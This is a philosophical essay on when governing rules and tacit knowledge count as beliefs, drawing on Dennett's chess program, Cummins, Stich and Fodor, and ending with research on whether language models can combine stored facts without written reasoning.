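Reber's evidence that this knowledge was unconscious was largely that people could not describe the rules, which proves little if they were using something else. In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it grammatical or ungrammatical. When treated as rules, the marked parts were reliable enough to explain how well participants had sorted the strings. David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that a test of awareness must cover the information people actually used and be as sensitive as the task in which they showed their learning. Asking people to describe a grammar may fail to meet both requirements, because they may have used pairs of letters instead, and because describing what one knows is harder than answering yes or no.

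Zoltan Dienes and colleagues looked at confidence instead. In 1995 they proposed that people have unconscious knowledge if they do better than chance on answers they believe are guesses. Suppose a participant calls 40 of her answers guesses and gets 26 right. Someone who really was guessing would do that well only about 4% of the time. Another sign is that people are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Both measures depend on honest and careful reports, because a cautious person may say "guess" despite having some idea of the answer.

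Dienes and Ryan Scott later distinguished judgement knowledge, which is knowledge that a particular string is grammatical, from structural knowledge, which is knowledge of what makes it grammatical. A native speaker of English is often certain that a sentence is wrong but unable to say why, and so has conscious judgement knowledge and unconscious structural knowledge. High confidence therefore does not prove that someone is aware of the rule. To assess structural knowledge, Dienes and Scott asked participants to give the basis for each answer, such as guesswork, intuition, memory or a rule.

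Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire found in 1992 that patients with amnesia sorted strings about as well as other people, though they were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. This suggests that the learning does not depend on consciously remembering particular strings. But tests of awareness cannot show that a rule is unstored, because a brain could store fragments, or even a sentence-like rule, that the person cannot consciously access.

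### Cases the test does not settle

Davies's test is easiest to apply when a system has a separate component for each rule. A neural network that has learned to read the 125 strings may have no component for b, just as the network trained on 16 propositions had no separate part for "dogs have fur". Schröder (1998) objects that Davies's criterion puts such networks in the same class as look-up tables. That grouping seems wrong, because a network might learn from 100 of the strings how to read the other 25, which a table could not do. Schröder's modified criterion draws on the idea that one physical basis can underlie several dispositions. He also suggests that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without causing anything. Davies denies that neural networks can have tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that large language models meet his conditions.

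Redundancy can mislead an investigator too. If Syst has two copies of its rule for b, and the second takes over when the first fails, then removing either copy doesn't affect what Syst can read. An investigator who looked only for lost abilities would conclude that the rule was not there. To detect it, they would have to disable both copies at once, or change one and see whether Syst's readings became inconsistent.

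Heal describes a case in which the test seems too easy to pass. You carry a spare heart inside your body. To predict what someone else's heart will do after they climb three flights of stairs, you unconsciously run an experiment on the spare, and the answer comes to mind. The heart's size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a group of your predictions. If illness altered one of these features, all the predictions in its group would change together, just as if you had revised one proposition in a theory of hearts. Heal argues that, by Davies's test, you have a tacit theory of the heart simply because you have a heart you can experiment on.

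Heal gives the example because of a dispute about whether people understand one another by using a theory of the mind or by using their own minds to simulate other people. If a spare heart counts as a theory of hearts, a mind used for simulation may count as a theory of minds, and the two sides no longer disagree. She notes that the heart is an odd sort of theory, since it could hardly be false if it resembled other hearts, and it is hard to imagine forgetting part of it. Requiring a theory to have a sentence-like form would exclude the heart, but it would also exclude the rule-implicit version of Syst, whose circuits contain no sentences. Counting the circuits but not the heart requires some other condition, which Davies's test doesn't provide.

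Even when a single component clearly causes the transitions, several rules may describe it equally well. Syst's circuit for b fits the rule that an initial b always sounds like the start of "bee", but it also fits the rule that b has this sound except before y, where it is silent. None of the 125 strings contains a y, so the two rules cover the same 25 transitions and have the same common causal factor.

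Saul Kripke raised a more general form of this problem in 1982, using the sum 68 + 57. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. All her past answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule that Kripke called "quaddition", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. An investigator can make some progress by finding out how she adds. If she adds the digits and carries, that method will give 125 for 68 + 57.

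However, her method will also go wrong on a sum with thousands of digits, because she will lose her place. We could say that she is following the rule for addition and has made a mistake, or that she is following a more limited rule that does not cover such long sums. The same thing is happening in her head under either description, so finding the common causal factor does not help us choose between them. It would be more useful to know whether she would accept a correction.

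## Deciding whether a governing rule is a belief

An investigator who has found a common causal factor behind the transitions that fall under a rule still has to ask whether the system believes the rule or is merely governed by it. Philosophers have argued about this largely through Dennett's example of a chess program that moves its queen too early.

### Dennett's chess program

In a review of Fodor's 1975 book on the language of thought, Dennett described a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." A player who brings out the queen, the strongest piece, in the first few moves often has to keep moving it to safety while the opponent gets other pieces into play. The remark was therefore useful, because anyone who accepted it could expect to chase that queen around the board. The program represented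 a great deal explicitly, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". Dennett called the habit an emergent property of the program's computations. He saw no reason to think that the beliefs we attribute to people correspond any more directly to the processes in their heads.

This challenged Fodor because, if the designer's remark is literally true, a system can have a belief and act on it without any representation that expresses it.

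Cummins noted that the remark might mean only that the program plays as if it had the goal of moving its queen early. He was more interested in a stronger reading, that the program contains information to that effect and that this information helps explain its play. He worked out how this could be true of a program that never constructs a goal about the queen.

The information might depend on the program's flow of control, the order in which it carries out its steps. The program might consider its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest, moving on to the next piece only if it has found no acceptable move so far. This order should keep the queen from moving early. But suppose the designer wrote the move-scoring routine with the later stages of the game in mind, so that it rewards aggression. If a move needs 6 points to be acceptable, and the best opening moves by pawns, knights and bishops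 get 3, 4 and 5, the program will soon consider the queen. By reaching that step, it has in effect assumed, far too early in the game, that no other move is aggressive enough.

The information might instead depend on how opponents play. Suppose the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre. Strong opponents exploit them, creating positions in which only the queen can protect the program's knights. The queen then comes out early in game after game, although nothing in the program concerns early queen moves. Cummins says that neither the programmer nor the program thinks the queen should come out early. If anyone has that goal, the opponent does. He compares the program to directions that use parked cars as landmarks. The directions usually work because the neighbours are usually home when someone follows them, but on some evenings the cars are elsewhere and the directions lead to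 the wrong place.

Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The machine carries out this instruction whenever it applies, but does not represent it as a fact about chess or as advice.

### An emergent tendency and a rule at work

The designer's remark predicts typical games equally well in all three cases, but only the program with the instruction is governed by a rule about early queen moves. If an engineer deletes that instruction, the queen stays at home in the opening, whoever the opponent is. The program that considers its pieces in order has no such instruction. An engineer could keep its queen at home by making the scoring less aggressive, but this would also change how it uses its pawns and knights throughout the game. The program with poor tactics moves its queen early partly because of something outside the machine.

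An investigator who can't read the code can tell some of these cases apart by changing the game. If both sides start without knights, the program with poor tactics has no knights to protect, so its queen should come out less often, while the program with the instruction will bring its queen out as before. Games against weak opponents would be another good test, since they wouldn't know how to exploit the bad tactics.

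The other two programs follow rules, such as "consider the lowest-rated piece first", and one could ask whether they believe those rules. But "get the queen out early" describes only a tendency that emerges from their rules under certain conditions. Because neither program follows it as a rule, the inquiry into whether they believe it stops at the third question set out earlier. The fourth question arises only for the program with the instruction.

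### Knowing a rule and executing it

To explain why an instruction is not a belief, Cummins uses the example of a program that finds faults in household appliances. Most people who can't get a toaster to start rely on a belief:

- (B) If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start.

They remember this, see that it might explain the trouble, and conclude that they should check the plug. An expert skips the reasoning and simply follows a rule:

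- (R) If the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in.

A program could have R in two ways. One is to store R in memory and look it up, in which case Cummins is willing to say that the program knows R. But it still doesn't know what a program with B knows. The program with R knows what to do, while the one with B has to work it out and so will be slower and make different mistakes. B also has other uses. A parent who wants to stop a child from starting the blender can infer from B that unplugging it will work, but can't infer this from R, which only covers what to do when an appliance fails.

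Alternatively, R might be an instruction that the program executes without representing it. Cummins thinks the program would then know neither R nor B, however good it is at finding faults. It would "have" the rule only in the sense that a rubber band has the rule "if pulled, stretch". The chess program is likewise disposed to bring its queen out early, but only the programmer believed that it should.

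One could object that the chess program knows how to deploy its queen early, even if it doesn't know that it should. Cummins replies that we attribute know-how to systems that think, but nobody says a rubber band knows how to stretch.

The rubber band example shows that following a rule isn't enough for belief, but it might still be enough in a system that also has beliefs about other things. The chess program differs from the rubber band because it has representations for its rule to connect. Its instruction takes it from a representation that the game has just begun to a choice among possible moves.

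Cummins's better argument relies on his two tests for belief, which are whether something can be used as a premise and whether it is open to evidence. The chess program's representations of the board can pass both, at least if the program can learn. Its instruction passes neither, because it is not represented to the program at all. Cummins still thinks instructions are the most basic part of explaining what a system does, since without them its knowledge would never lead to action.

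A rule can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. For example, an engineer could give the program a counter that deletes the queen instruction after ten lost games. The rule would then respond, crudely, to evidence that it was bad, but the program still couldn't reason from it.

### States that help to produce beliefs

People also have states that carry information and affect what they believe without seeming to be beliefs. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich called these states subdoxastic, from the Greek *doxa*, "belief". One of his examples is whatever states store the grammar of a person's language. When a speaker hears a new sentence, these states help produce the belief that it is grammatical, but the speaker can't say where that belief came from.

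Depth perception is another example. The psychologist Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the dots looked flat. When he shifted a block of dots sideways in one copy, the block appeared in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. The visual system must have registered the difference between the images, but the viewers knew only that some dots looked closer than others.

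In a third case, the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. They regularly found the retouched face more attractive, but couldn't say why. The size of the pupils affected their judgement, so some state in them had recorded it.

According to Stich, states like these lack two features of ordinary beliefs. The first is access to consciousness. A cooperative, attentive, normal adult who believes something will generally say so when asked and be aware of believing it. Speakers have no such access to the rules of their grammar. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by supposing that some mechanism blocks access that the person would otherwise have.

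The Hess case is harder, because a man might notice the pupils if someone asked about them. Stich suggests that the question then leads him to form a new belief rather than uncovering one he already had. Asking a woman for her mother's maiden name, by contrast, brings to mind something she already believed.

The other feature is inferential integration, the ability of a belief to combine with many other beliefs as a premise. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", since almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs. Suppose your brain has stored a grammatical rule r, and you come to believe that if r is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, even though your brain has stored r. A linguist who believed both r and the conditional would draw that conclusion at once. Your stored rule has the same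 content as the linguist's belief, but it leads only to beliefs about what people are saying and which sentences are well formed.

Beliefs are also easier to acquire. A person could come to believe that a dot on their left retina was slightly out of line because a scientist told them or they read it off an instrument. Neither could produce the state that the visual system uses to work out depth.

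Stich's examples make governing beliefs harder to defend, because he assumes for the sake of argument that the brain stores the rules of grammar. If a stored rule can fail to be a belief because only one specialised part of the mind can use it, a rule with no representation of its own seems even less likely to be one. His examples also imply that a stored sentence is an explicit belief only if the system as a whole, and not just one component, uses it as true.

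Harman was willing to call such states beliefs. He held that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onwards, and that inference takes us from some beliefs to others, so the stimulations themselves must be beliefs. Stich accepts that inference may well go that far down, which he regards as an empirical question, but he rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. If we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new word for the ones that people can report and reason with freely. Stich also points out that Harman had trouble saying what the perceiver was supposed to believe. Most people know nothing about how their retinas are being stimulated, so the belief couldn't be about that, and Harman suggested that there might be no way to put it into words.

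This reply also applies to rules. Even if someone can't make certain inferences without a rule, as the regress argument requires of some rules, it doesn't follow that they believe the rule.

### When access and integration come apart

In the examples so far, access and integration are either both present or both absent, and Stich suspects that this is no accident. A post on the Brains Blog that borrows his title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a case of access without integration. Suppose you can consciously judge that some principle of syntax is correct, and you believe that if it is, Chomsky is mistaken, but you have no disposition to infer that he is mistaken. It seems natural to say that you believe the principle and are failing to reason from it. If so, a belief needn't be inferentially integrated. The post favors distinguishing beliefs by their connection to consciousness.

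A defender of integration can answer that one missed conclusion doesn't make a belief isolated. Lewis for some time didn't notice that his three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway were inconsistent, but he could use each of them in much other reasoning. If you couldn't use the principle of syntax in any reasoning, it would be less clear that you believed it, even if you said the words sincerely.

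Martin Davies examined both of these marks, conscious access and integration, in 1989 and doubted that either makes a difference in principle between beliefs and other states. A little extra wiring might give someone conscious access to a state without changing what the state does, and it would seem odd to say that the wiring had turned it into a belief. Integration is a matter of degree. A rule might contribute to three kinds of conclusion or three thousand, and we have no basis for saying how many would make it a belief.

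### Many projects, and the right concepts

Evans had given a related reason in 1981 for denying that speakers believe the rules of their language. He thought that a belief can serve many different projects. He contrasted a rat that avoids a food which once made it ill with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat's state only keeps it away from the food. The person may also avoid the food, but might instead hide it from a child or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else they believe and want. A speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar is like the rat's state, because it is used only for speaking and understanding.

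Evans's idea suggests a test for the chess program. Suppose the engineer changes its goal, so that it now tries to lose. If the program believed that moving the queen early was a good way to win, it should now keep its queen at home. But the instruction will go on bringing the queen out, because it is tied to a stage of the game and not to anything the program is trying to achieve. (Moving the queen early may help the program lose, but that is luck.)

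Davies tried to distinguish beliefs from other states more clearly by the concepts that beliefs require. To believe that whales are mammals, a person must have the concepts of a whale and a mammal. Evans had proposed a condition on having a concept, the Generality Constraint. It requires that anyone who can think that Ann is tall, and can also think about Bob, be able to think that Bob is tall. A five-year-old may use the English passive correctly, but the rule for forming it mentions past participles, and most five-year-olds can't think about those, even to wonder whether French has them. So the state that guides the child's speech isn't a belief about past participles, and it still wouldn't be one if it became conscious.

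This argument doesn't depend on degrees of integration, but it applies only to rules that use unfamiliar concepts, such as those of grammar and the geometry of vision. It gives no reason to deny that someone believes shops are always shut before they open, because most people who follow that rule know what shops and opening hours are.

Whether a governing rule is a belief also depends on what it takes to have a concept, which is disputed. Dennett's *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) discusses a young child who uses the word "father" and recognises his own father, but gives no sign of having the concepts of a male or a parent. One could say that the child acquires the adult concept gradually, as he learns more about fathers. On Fodor's theory, a concept gets its content from what it stands for, not from its connections with other concepts, so the child might already have the full concept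 despite failing every test for it. If Fodor is right, it is hard to establish that someone lacks a concept, which makes Davies's argument harder to apply.

It also matters whether we attribute the state to the person or to a part of the person. Drayson observes that crediting people with states they can't put into words raises problems about their rationality, their concepts and their knowledge of their own minds, and that philosophers respond differently depending on which attribution they make. It is less troubling to say that a part of the child's brain carries information about past participles than that the child has beliefs about them, but someone who retreats to the first claim is no longer claiming that the child believes the rule.

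### The case for counting rules as beliefs

Dennett's intentional stance judges a belief attribution by how well it predicts behaviour, rather than by the kind of internal state behind that behaviour. The designer's remark about the queen does well by this standard. An opponent who has never seen the code can use the remark to plan an attack, and would learn little of practical use from a printout. At least against strong opponents, the remark predicts the program's play equally well whether the program contains an instruction about the queen or just has poor tactics.

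Schwitzgebel also looks to the overall pattern, which in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) includes behaviour and feelings, such as surprise at finding no beer in the fridge. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* compares the pattern to a personality trait such as being smart, which we can recognise in someone without being able to specify exactly how smart people think and act.

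On this view, it doesn't matter whether a person stores a generalisation, derives it or merely follows it as a rule. They believe it if they plan their day, feel surprise and draw conclusions just as a believer would. Drawing conclusions is part of this pattern, so Schwitzgebel and Stich would look at much of the same evidence.

### Fodor's reply to Dennett

In *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Aydede describes Fodor's answer in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Fodor agreed that the chess example can't be treated as a belief the program was merely ready to form, because the program actually operates on it. People's reasoning raises the same problem, since they constantly use modus ponens without representing it.

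Fodor's solution was to separate a system's rules from its data structures, the representations that the rules operate on. His theory requires the data structures to be explicitly represented, because a process can't manipulate something that isn't there. Rules can be explicit too, but they don't have to be, and some must be built in. So a thought that occurs in someone's reasoning and plays a causal role there must have a representation, but the rule that leads from one thought to the next need not. Attitudes that a person isn't currently reasoning with can follow from explicit ones, as derived beliefs do. Aydede adds that the chess program clearly represents the board and the pieces, so a few rules that emerge from the way it runs don't undermine Fodor's theory.

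Dennett said that the program has a belief without a representation. Fodor answers that it has a rule, and that rules don't need representations. This makes his theory consistent with the example, but it doesn't show that the program lacks the belief, because it assumes that following a rule isn't a way of believing it, which is the point in dispute. Fodor needs an independent reason for treating rules differently from beliefs, such as Cummins's premise test or Evans's point about projects.

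In his review of *Psychosemantics*, Dennett challenges the realism behind Fodor's reply, though he doesn't return to the chess program. Hardly anyone denies that we need to talk about beliefs in everyday life, but Dennett says he has yet to see an argument that this makes beliefs definite internal states, each with its own content and effects. He compares Fodor's theory to early genetics. Biologists learned a lot by treating genes as separate items, each spelled out in a stretch of DNA, and they could still give up that picture when they understood the mechanisms better. Treating beliefs as internal sentences might be a useful simplification of the same kind.

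He also asks what Fodor would say to someone who accepts that there are internal states that have content and cause behaviour, but thinks they are too unlike beliefs to support our ordinary explanations. States that register the size of a pupil or the position of a dot are examples. A mind could be full of such states and rules connecting them, yet contain nothing that corresponds neatly to the things we say people believe.

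### What causes a believer to act

In the more recent dispute with the representationalists Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, Schwitzgebel argues that representationalism has trouble with causes and borderline cases as well as with tacit belief. The difficulty with causes is specifying which representation produced an action. When Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer, the cause might be a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, or that there are at least three bottles in the usual place. A representationalist seems committed to saying that exactly one of these, or some exact group of them, caused her to get up. Schwitzgebel thinks this is like insisting that a single sentence states the one true cause of the First World War.

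The other difficulty is that people often half believe things. A driver reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, then sets off towards it as usual and remembers the email only on the way. Before remembering, did the driver believe that the bridge was closed? Schwitzgebel says that once we have described what the driver was disposed to do, say and feel, there is nothing left to find out about whether the driver believed it.

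Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the driver had stored the information but failed to retrieve it. Psychologists can test whether someone has failed to retrieve information or has lost it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people keep beliefs in separate fragments, so the fragment that would have corrected the driver's route may have been inactive.

They also argue that dispositions alone can't explain behaviour. A glass's fragility doesn't make it break unless something hits it, and a person's disposition to go to the fridge likewise needs some mental event to set it off. They propose that this event is the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist might answer that the real cause is whatever state underlies the disposition. They reply that if this is a kind of brain state, nobody has found brain areas that correspond to particular beliefs, and if it is a psychological state,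 it looks very much like a representation. Schwitzgebel accepts that some mechanism produces Cynthia's behaviour and that it may be partly representational. He denies only that its parts must match the beliefs we attribute to her.

The causal argument is stronger for particular beliefs than for rules. When the chess program reaches the opening, it activates the representation "it is early in the game", which triggers a queen move. The instruction makes that representation lead to that move. So we can explain the move completely in terms of internal causes, without a representation of the rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can accept this explanation and deny that the rule is a belief. A dispositionalist can also accept it, but still say that a person with the right overall pattern of dispositions would believe the rule.

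This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "belief". But when we call something a belief, we also expect it to behave like other beliefs. For example, we expect people to give it up when they learn that it is false, and to use it when their goals change. An investigator can check whether a particular rule meets these expectations.

### Rubber bands and people

Attributing a belief to something is justified only if it lets us predict things that we couldn't have predicted as easily without it, as it does for the chess program. This is the reply to a common complaint about accounts like Dennett's, that they make everything a believer. One could say that a rubber band believes someone is pulling it and wants to stretch, but we already knew that it would stretch. Dennett's *True Believers* answers a similar objection about a lectern, which might be said to believe that it is at the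 centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. That description predicts that the lectern will stay put, which we also knew already. On Schwitzgebel's account, the rubber band is even further from being a believer, because it feels no surprise and draws no conclusions.

Dennett has a more serious problem in deciding what the chess program believes. Its typical games fit "I should get my queen out early", but they may fit "I should play aggressively from the start" or "I should guard my knights with my queen" just as well. An observer could tell these apart by testing the program from strange starting positions and against weak opponents, but would then be finding out which rule the program was running. The designer's remark might turn out to summarize the program's games against strong players well but not its play in general.

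An account that requires beliefs to respond to evidence and combine freely with other beliefs may be too strict, because it could exclude much of what people sincerely assert. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* discusses people who say one thing and act as if they believed another. Intellectualists hold that only the state behind what these people say is sophisticated enough to be a belief. Tamar Gendler defends this view by appealing to sensitivity to evidence, and Stich by appealing to integration with other beliefs. The paper replies that intellectualists overestimate the sophistication of verbal states and underestimate that of non-verbal ones. It argues that both kinds of state meet both standards imperfectly, so they are equally good candidates for belief.

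Suppose a manager says that confidence is no guide to accuracy, but accepts whatever the most confident person in a meeting says. It would be arbitrary to require her habit of trusting confident people to respond perfectly to evidence before we count it as a belief, but not require the same of her stated view. If we apply the same tests to both, we may have to say that she has two conflicting beliefs, or that she only partly believes each.

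### A checklist for three cases

These questions assume that an investigator has found a rule at work but no stored copy of it. The chess program in the table is the one with the instruction. Ruth always trusts confident speakers but has never had the thought that they are usually right. Her column lists the results that would support saying she believes they are.

| Question | Rubber band | Chess program | Ruth |
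|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule connect representations? | No | Yes, "it is early" with a queen move | Yes, "he said so confidently" with "it is true" |
| Can the system reason from what the rule says? | No | No | She concludes that a hesitant witness is less reliable |
| Does contrary evidence weaken the rule? | No | Not without a special mechanism | Her trust falls when confident people prove wrong |
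| Does it serve different goals? | No | No, the queen comes out even if the aim is to lose | She can use it to pick someone likely to be wrong |
| Does the system have the concepts? | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Can it become aware of the rule? | No | No | She recognises it when asked |
| Does the rest of its behaviour fit? | No | Only its early moves | A confident person's mistake surprises her |

The first question rules out the rubber band on any plausible account. The chess program passes that question but fails nearly all the others, so its instruction isn't a belief on a strict view and matches only a small part of Schwitzgebel's pattern. A follower of Dennett can still say the program thinks it should get its queen out early, because that description predicts how it plays.

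Whether Ruth's rule counts as a belief depends on how she does on these questions, and some deserve more weight than others. Recognising the rule when asked is weak evidence, since she may form the belief on the spot, like the man who notices the pupils after someone mentions them. It is better to begin with her choices. An investigator could ask her to play a game in which she wins money by picking the contestant who will get the next question wrong. If she picks the one who hesitates, she is using the connection between confidence and accuracy for a purpose unrelated to accepting what people tell her.

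If Ruth succeeds in this game, the bare rule "if someone says it confidently, accept it" can't explain her success by itself, because it applies only when she has heard a confident statement. So the investigator should check again whether she stores the generalisation after all, or derives it from memories of confident people who were right. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would expect a stored belief here, or else an association between confidence and truth. But Ruth, unlike the chess program, can also imagine a confident contestant and a hesitant one, notice which of them she would believe, and choose accordingly. By applying her rule to imagined cases, she can use its content in other reasoning as she would use a premise, even though she has never stored it. This makes hers the best case for counting a governing rule as a belief.

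The other important test is whether Ruth's trust responds to evidence, and it might not. Suppose she watches a very confident contestant answer 40 true-or-false questions and get 20 right, and she agrees that he would have done as well by tossing a coin. If she then hesitates to accept his next answer, her trust is responding to evidence as a belief should. If she takes his word for it again, and would do the same after another 40 questions, she has a habit that she can't reason herself out of, and calling it a belief adds little.

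## Whether language models believe what follows from what they have learned

Most of what follows from a language model's training text is never stated in it. A model may read in one document that Russ is married to Hay and in another that Hay was born in a city called Showing, without reading that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. Under the test of swift derivability, the model believes this if it could derive it quickly from what it stores. With people, we could measure "quickly" in seconds. With a language model, "quickly" could mean two different things, which can lead to opposite verdicts.

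### One pass or a stretch of writing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed series of layers, called a pass, which gives a probability for every possible next token. If "quickly" means within one pass, the model must work out the answer within those layers, however hard the question is. If it means within a stretch of written reasoning (chain of thought), the model can write down an intermediate conclusion and use it in later passes, as a person does when multiplying 78 by 67 on paper instead of in their head.

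Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented Russ, Hay and hundreds of other characters so that no model could have read about them. They fine-tuned four models (trained them further) on the facts, wording each fact in 30 ways and keeping the marriage and the birthplace in separate examples. For 450 of the 693 couples, they also trained the models on the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn what such questions require. They then tested the models on the combined questions about the other 243 couples. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance.

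With the same stored facts, the proposition that Russ's spouse was born in Showing is a derived belief if we allow the model a few sentences of writing, but not if we allow only one pass. The longer limit is the right one for predicting how a model will act after planning in writing. There must still be some limit, because a model might solve a hard mathematics problem after pages of reasoning, and it would be odd to say it had believed the answer all along. The single pass is better for finding out what a model takes for granted while writing about something else, since it won't stop to work the matter out.

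*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why writing out intermediate steps helps so much. The result concerns a one-layer network that has to follow a chain of k facts about N items, with R kinds of relation between them. If the network answers in one pass, the list of numbers representing each item must grow in length with Rᵏ log N, unless the network's width grows with N × R instead. If it writes out the steps, a length that grows with R log N + k is enough. With ten relations, going from a chain of two facts to a chain of four raises Rᵏ from 100 to 10,000 but adds only 2 to R log N + k.

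### Why two known facts may not combine

Balesni and colleagues looked for what kept the models from answering. A pass goes through the layers in one direction, so the model has to identify Hay before it can look up where Hay was born. If it stores the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, it identifies Hay too late. But if this were the only problem and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and the models would have answered about half the questions. Training the marriages into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into later ones made almost no difference. Rewarding the model for representing "Hay" partway through the pass didn't help either.

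Models did better than chance in one pass if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt. Llama could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught it the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who created a given person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered only about 20% of the combined questions, when it would have answered about 65% if it had always combined the facts it recalled. No training text could have contained the answers, so it must have combined some of the facts itself.

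*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) suggests that training teaches the model to produce "Hay" after "Russ is married to", and that the internal state which produces a name may be no use for looking up facts about its bearer. The paper supports this with evidence from 1,302 real works whose authors the model Qwen2.5-7B could name. For 78% of the works, the author was among the ten words that the model's internal state most favoured at the end of "[title] was written by". At the matching point in "The person who wrote [title] died in", the figure was at most 0.1% at every layer examined. When the researchers replaced the state at that point with the one the model has when it reads the author's name, accuracy on these two-step questions rose from 27% to 39%.

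They also found a way to rewrite a stored fact so that the model could use it to work out another. Rewriting one fact raised accuracy on the questions that depended on it from 75% to 89%, even for wordings absent from the training. But rewriting 120 facts about one relation hardly changed accuracy for the model's other facts about that relation (from 54% to 56%). This suggests that much of the difficulty is in how the model stores each fact, since a single missing rule for combining facts should have affected all the facts alike.

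*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews other studies that found the intermediate item inside the model, but in a form that later layers often fail to use. The network's design also matters. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested networks on two-step questions whose intermediate item had never appeared in a two-step question during training. A standard network answered almost none of them. They then built networks that run through their layers twice and pass the intermediate item to the second run as if it were a word in the input. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, such a network improved and then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts.

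### How far recent models get

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched off written reasoning in 15 open models and tested them on questions that combine up to six real facts. For example, "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" combines two. To test memory, they used a question only when the model could answer each step separately. Three leading models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-fact questions and at most 12% of those with four or more facts.

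The same models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts, using invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains. They got every two-fact question right and at least 94% of the three-fact questions. So they can follow a short chain in one pass, and their trouble with two facts comes mainly from having to recall them. Their accuracy fell on longer chains. With six facts, Kimi was right 29% of the time and the other two models did no better than chance.

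Results vary a good deal with the task. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best frontier models could reliably track data through five or six steps of a lookup task without writing anything down. But in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could barely manage two steps. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, the best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of this advantage. The ability to combine facts in one pass therefore seems to develop late, with more parameters or more training.

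A model can answer correctly without deriving the answer, because it may have read the director's birth year in an article about *Jaws*. Detkov and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding chains in which the database directly linked items that should have been further apart. Failures are easier to interpret if the model knows each step. *Omanic* (2026) reports that even when models had answered every step correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right without written reasoning. For the rest, the explicit base contained the premises, but the models could not reach the conclusion in one pass.

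### The reversal curse

Language models often fail to reverse a sentence they have learned, though this hardly seems to take an inference, as going from Russ to his spouse's birthplace does. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. When the sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could name the person described 96.7% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, it almost never produced the name in response to the description, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Yet GPT-3 could reverse a sentence nearly every time when the prompt contained it.

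Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They suggest that learning from "A is B" adjusts a model to predict B from A, and that this adjustment doesn't depend on whether the model will later have to predict A from B. Other training methods do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%.

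"Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" express the same proposition. If GPT-4 believes that proposition, it has no reversed fact left to derive, but it can retrieve the belief only from Cruise's name and not from his mother's. People have milder forms of this problem. Someone learning French may know at once that *coude* means "elbow" but be unable to think of the French for "elbow". People also find it harder to recite a memorised sequence backwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's.

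### Missing beliefs and blocked access

Newer models still have this difficulty. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but can't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and asking it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two that kept the fact's original order and two that reversed it.

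The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without written or hidden reasoning, they failed to recall 25% to 33%. When the models could reason first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The definitions account for some of the gap, because a model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passed all four.

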